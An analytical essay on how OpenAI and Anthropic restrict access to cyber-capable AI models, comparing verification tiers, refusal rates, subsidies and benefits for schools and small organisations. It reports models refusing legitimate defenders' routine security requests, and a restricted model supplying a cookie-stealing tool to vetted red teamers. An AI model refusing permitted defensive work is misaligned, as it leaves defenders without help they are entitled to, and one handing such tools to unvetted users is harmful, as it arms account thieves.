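On 2 June 2026 Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models in Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber led Cisco's tests of attack skills, so at least one rival had caught up, but OpenAI restricts who can use it. An open-weight model with the same abilities would be a bigger change. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested how well models find flaws, but not how well they exploit them. The open-weight GLM-5.1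 with good instructions found more than four fifths as many flaws as GPT-5.5. Restricting the best models therefore reduces attackers' ability to find flaws, but still leaves them much of it.

### Who gets the strongest models

Ordinary OpenAI and Anthropic accounts have filters that block many requests for help with hacking. Defenders need some of the same help, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the models had often refused requests from many of them. Both companies now give approved defenders versions of their models with fewer limits.

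OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber, its first programme for such defenders, before Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, according to CyberScoop. The OpenAI programme became part of Daybreak in May 2026. Daybreak had three levels at its launch. The first was GPT-5.5 for general use. The second gave verified defenders the same model with fewer restrictions, for work such as analysing malicious software and checking patches. The third, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialised work such as authorised red teaming.

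In August OpenAI reorganised the restricted levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen ordinary customers' requests. The models can still refuse requests because of their training. Red offers models that OpenAI trained to refuse less often and to do better at some kinds of advanced security work. OpenAI measured the difference using requests for advanced tasks, such as bypassing a login or combining flaws into an attack.

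| Access | Model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Blue barely differs from an ordinary account here because the test consists of work that OpenAI reserves for Red. OpenAI says Blue helps with everyday defence, but its announcement gives no refusal rates for such work, so it is unclear how far Blue resolves the defenders' complaint. Sources also disagree about what Red allows. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) says customers can't use GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for weak points in live systems. But OpenAI cites testing live systems as an example of what GPT-5.6 Sol refuses, and says it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to address such refusals. SiliconANGLE has probably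 attributed the limit of the older model, Sol, to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

A completion rate of 95% makes the checks on users very important. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to supply a tool that gets round a Mac's password protection and decrypts the cookies Chrome stores. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so a thief who copies them may be able to enter an account without its password. A thief would want such a tool, but a red team might also need it to test a client's defences.

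OpenAI therefore verifies applicants' identities, monitors what they do, limits permitted uses and requires legal attestations. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device used to log in, so a stolen password isn't enough to get into an account. An approved person could still misuse the model, and OpenAI has to rely on monitoring and the threat of legal action to deal with that.

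Anthropic began with a much smaller group. Project Glasswing started in April 2026 with Cisco, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies as partners, plus more than 40 organisations that build or maintain important software. In June it added about 150 more, in industries such as power, water and healthcare, and 9to5Mac (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO is among them. Since October, Anthropic has run a programme with three levels of access, and Glasswing members move into one called Specialized Access. Individuals on paid plans can also apply, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). At the end of November, verified defenders in the American public sector gained access to the newest model, Mythos 5.2, through a government section of Amazon's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*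 (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early programme | Trusted Access for Cyber, announced before Glasswing | Project Glasswing, April 2026, about 50 organisations |
| Size later in 2026 | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in Daybreak (September) | About 200 organisations in Glasswing (June) |
| Present levels | Blue and Red | Three tiers |
| Access without using the model directly | Partners' products and services | Claude Security, with partners' products planned |
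| Financial help | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support | Up to $100 million in credits, then $35 million for open-source security |

In spring, Anthropic chose its partners, while OpenAI invited applications. Their approaches have since become quite similar. OpenAI has become stricter with its strongest model, which it first gave to a small group of approved customers, and Anthropic has opened applications to far more people.

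NATO's communications agency, an example of a large defender, has used up to 300 billion tokens a month (a token is a word or part of a word, and providers measure use in tokens). At the list price of Claude Mythos 5.2, that would cost between $2.4 million and $12 million, depending on the mix of text read and written, though NATO's price from OpenAI may be very different. Zorz quotes the agency's general manager, Dylan Browne, as saying that the experience will help it "optimise costs, evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions", which suggests that the agency is still working out what this use is worth.

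Other European results provide more evidence about benefits. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and its emergency team, CERT-EU, used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed about 84 (95%). This is better evidence than a vendor's own false positive rate because the software's maintainers made the judgement. However, the confirmation rate doesn't show how many reports the agencies had already discarded.

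### Restricting access or widening it

The main argument for restriction is that it gives defenders time. While few others had a comparable model, Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. A small group can also protect many people. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. If one of them fixes its product, its customers benefit without using Mythos themselves.

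This works much less well for a badly configured network or for software that a company writes for itself, because no vendor will scan either. OpenAI says it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic partly agrees, since it expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. If that means 200,000, Glasswing had reached 0.1% of them by June and Daybreak about 1% by September.

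Restricting access also gives the companies power over their own industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security company with access can offer customers something that a rival without it can't. Governments can intervene too. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that an American export-control order suspended all access to Mythos 5 in June, and that Anthropic needed official permission to restore it for selected organisations. Because the controls used to cut off attackers can also cut off defenders, a hospital could lose a tool it relies on, perhaps during an incident.

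In August Anthropic began to offer a middle option through its Claude Security product. A customer chooses some code and receives a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but can't ask Claude Mythos 5 for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards an attack.

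For most organisations, the scanning product is better than access to the model itself, because they want fixes and have nobody trained to direct a security model. The product carries some risk, since a description of an unpatched flaw helps an attacker even without an exploit, and anyone could download an open-source program and submit it for scanning. Anthropic says the product scans code the customer owns, but doesn't explain in its announcement how it checks ownership. Still, an attacker who has to write the exploit with a weaker model has more work to do, and the provider has a record of who requested the scan.

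Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can get a comparable one, so the case for restriction weakens as such models spread. It remains strong for models that can write complete exploits and have no open-weight equivalent. It is weak for routine work, such as reading logs and checking patches, where refusals slow defenders down and withhold little that attackers couldn't learn elsewhere.

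### An expert for every school

Hintz predicted that within three years schools, local governments and small businesses would have the same level of protection as a large technology company. Falling prices should help. In April Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, which is 68% less than Mythos Preview cost about seven months earlier. Small models such as Antares cost far less to run.

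In September 2026, OpenAI also announced a substantial subsidy of $1 billion for organisations with few resources, which it aims for them to use within six months. Water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers get priority. But if the whole amount were split equally among the roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States, including school districts, each would get about $11,000, once. The subsidy is due to run out around March 2027, more than two years before Hintz's deadline, and districts that have come to depend on the tools will then need their own money to keep using them.

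Schools may also have to wait. OpenAI doesn't list them among its priorities, although a public school district might qualify as part of local government. Their most likely route is a pilot with MS-ISAC, an American organisation that shares security information and support among state and local bodies. MS-ISAC's members include schools, but the pilot begins with a small group of public bodies and water systems.

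Few schools have anyone to put in charge of an agent. In a 2023 survey by CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, 66% of American districts had no full-time security employee. An agent may reduce a hundred alerts to six, but somebody still has to read the six and decide, for example, whether to lock the headteacher's account during exams. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since it offers training and practical help along with the credits. Its partners also sell managed services, in which their own staff use the models on the customer's behalf. For a school, this is far more realistic than learning to run agents itself.

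Agents have made their greatest progress at searching source code, but schools write hardly any software, so they have little direct use for this ability. In December 2024 an intruder used a stolen password to enter the support portal of PowerSchool, whose software stores pupils' records for thousands of schools, and copied data on tens of millions of pupils. Even an excellent agent at one of those schools could have done little about it. The schools needed better security at PowerSchool, which fits Patel's remark about weak suppliers. Schools will probably benefit first from agents that their suppliers use.

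Adoption is slow even among large companies. BriefGlance's *Cisco Extends Zero Trust to AI Agents, Aims to Accelerate Enterprise Adoption* reports that in a Cisco survey from early 2026, 85% of enterprises were experimenting with AI agents but only 5% had moved them into production. The survey covered all kinds of agents, not just security agents, and Cisco used it to promote products meant to close that gap. The numbers have probably risen since. The average school was almost certainly further behind than the enterprises surveyed.

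By mid-2029, many schools may well have agents, bought as part of a service, that monitor logins and handle routine alerts. Those schools are unlikely to be as well protected as a large technology company, because the company will also have hundreds of specialists to direct its agents.

### Are organisations without agents less secure?

Hintz said that people who don't become skilled with agents "will inherently be less secure". No published comparison of break-ins at organisations with and without agents seems to support this yet. The available trials measured how fast analysts worked and how often they were right. The improvements in speed and accuracy ought to reduce the harm from attacks, but nobody has measured by how much.

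Comparing organisations that adopt agents early with those that don't would be misleading. Early adopters tend to have more money and larger security teams, so they would probably suffer fewer successful attacks per employee even if the agents had no effect. They also keep better records and so notice more intrusions, which could make them look worse.

If more districts applied for MS-ISAC's pilot than it could accept, the organisers could solve much of this problem by choosing among them at random and comparing serious break-ins at the districts accepted and those turned away. The trial would need roughly 1,100 districts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference after a year, assuming that 10% of districts normally suffer a serious break-in each year and that agents cut that by a third. That is a large trial, but MS-ISAC serves thousands of organisations. The organisers would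 also have to record incidents that the agents caused, such as wrongly locked accounts, and any in which attackers took over an agent, which Cisco warns would give them a new capability.

The word "inherently" is the weakest part of the claim. A small charity that keeps its files with a good cloud provider, updates its laptops automatically and requires two-factor authentication may be safer than a company that has given a poorly supervised agent control of its accounts. Organisations also don't need to be skilled with agents to be protected by them. A school with a managed service may benefit from agents even if nobody on its staff knows how they work.

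The evidence for some basic defences is much better. Researchers at Microsoft estimated in 2023 that multifactor authentication cut the risk of account compromise by more than 99%, and by 98.6% where the password had already leaked. Microsoft sells the service, and the researchers compared existing accounts instead of assigning protection at random, so the true effect may be smaller. But stolen passwords are so common that even a smaller effect would matter a great deal.

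Verizon's 2025 report, which covers attacks from before the current AI models, found that attackers got in with stolen credentials in 22% of break-ins and by exploiting software flaws in 20%. If multifactor authentication stopped 90% of the break-ins that used stolen credentials, it would prevent about 20 in every 100 break-ins overall. Agents that halved the break-ins through software flaws by speeding up patching would prevent 10. Both numbers are probably too high, because some attackers would find another way in. Agents will compare better if AI makes break-ins through software flaws more common. For an organisation that has neither, multifactor authentication is the better first purchase. It is cheap, and many online services already include it.

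A second proof of identity doesn't stop every attack. A thief with stolen cookies may be able to enter an account after its owner has completed both login checks, and a second proof can't protect a server with a flaw that attackers can exploit without logging in. Cisco sells agents, but it acknowledges in its guide that many successful attacks still use well-known weaknesses, and that doing the basics better will often reduce risk sooner than new technology alone. It also argues that the basics won't be enough against faster attacks, which is plausible for a bank or a power company that skilled attackers single out.

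Agents can also help with basic security. An agent might give the one person who looks after a school's computers a list of every account without multifactor authentication, every laptop that has missed an update and every former teacher who can still log in. These checks don't require the strongest model or permission to change anything.
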